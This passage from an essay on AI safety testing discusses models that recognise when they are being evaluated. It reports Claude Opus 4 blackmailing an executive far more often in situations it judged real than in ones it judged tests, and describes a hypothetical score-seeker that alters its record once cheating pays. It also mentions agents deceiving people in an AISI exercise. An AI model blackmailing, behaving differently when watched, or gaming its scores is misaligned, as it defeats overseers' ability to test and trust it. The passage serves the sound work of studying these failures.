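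Lynch and colleagues looked for this effect by asking Claude Opus 4 to state, before it acted, whether it thought the blackmail scenario was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it said it was being tested. The gap doesn't prove that recognizing a test caused the restraint, because a model's statement may not reflect what drives its behavior, and something else in its reasoning could have produced both the statement and the choice. But if recognition does have an effect this large, test results can be very misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves in 50 percent of the situations it takes to be real and 5 percent of those it takes to be tests. If it recognizes 80 percent of tests, testers will see it misbehave in 14 percent of them. If it mistakes 10 percent of real situations for tests, it will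 misbehave in about 45 percent of real situations.

Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. It might attack a network *because* it thinks the network is fake, much as some of Milgram's participants may have gone to 450 volts because they doubted the shocks. The test would then be a mimic, because it would make a model that would leave real people alone behave like a dangerous one. AISI names awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its September results. It is also unsure how far the agents in July understood that they were dealing with real people, and describes the evidence so far as mixed. So we can't correct these rates simply by raising them.

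How well models recognize tests depends on the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to classify transcripts as tests or real use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92. In a more recent study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026), none of the four models tested could reliably tell simulated research work from real use, and the study confirmed no case of sabotage.

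Even so, a model that can't reliably sort transcripts may still suspect that it is being tested, and Souly lists such recognition among the study's remaining limitations. Testers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test, but a model may act on a suspicion without writing it down. OpenAI says that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

### What a clean record supports

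Souly's four models have a clean record, and so does GPT-5.5 in AISI's simulation. How much we can conclude from such a record depends first on the number of runs. The five other models in the July exercise averaged about nine runs each, and a model with a 20 percent chance of misbehaving in each run would have no misbehavior in nine runs about 13 percent of the time. After 300 independent runs with no misbehavior, we can be 95 percent confident that the rate in those situations is below 1 percent, but a rate just below 1 percent could still mean many failures a day in a widely used system.

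Repeating the same test won't show what the system would do with different options. The score-seeker would pass every test until it was skilled enough that altering the record was worth the risk. Voudouris and colleagues hope to infer behavior in dangerous situations from behavior in safe ones, as engineers estimate a material's strength without breaking it. This works best when the material bends before it breaks. The score-seeker shows no similar early sign, because it goes straight from never cheating to cheating every day.

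Varying the incentive, as their third step requires, would expose it earlier. If testers made the altered record worth 100 points instead of 50, a score-seeker with only a 15 percent chance of success would expect 15 points from trying. That is more than the 10 it gets for fixing bugs, so it would try at once. If a system also passed this test, the company would have much better grounds for trusting the next version. But the testers would first have to suspect that the system valued points.

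AISI faces the same problem. It found past incidents a valuable guide when assessing Astra, but says it is still an urgent and open question how to spot failures that no earlier model has shown. In the July exercise, it did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people, because until then it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.
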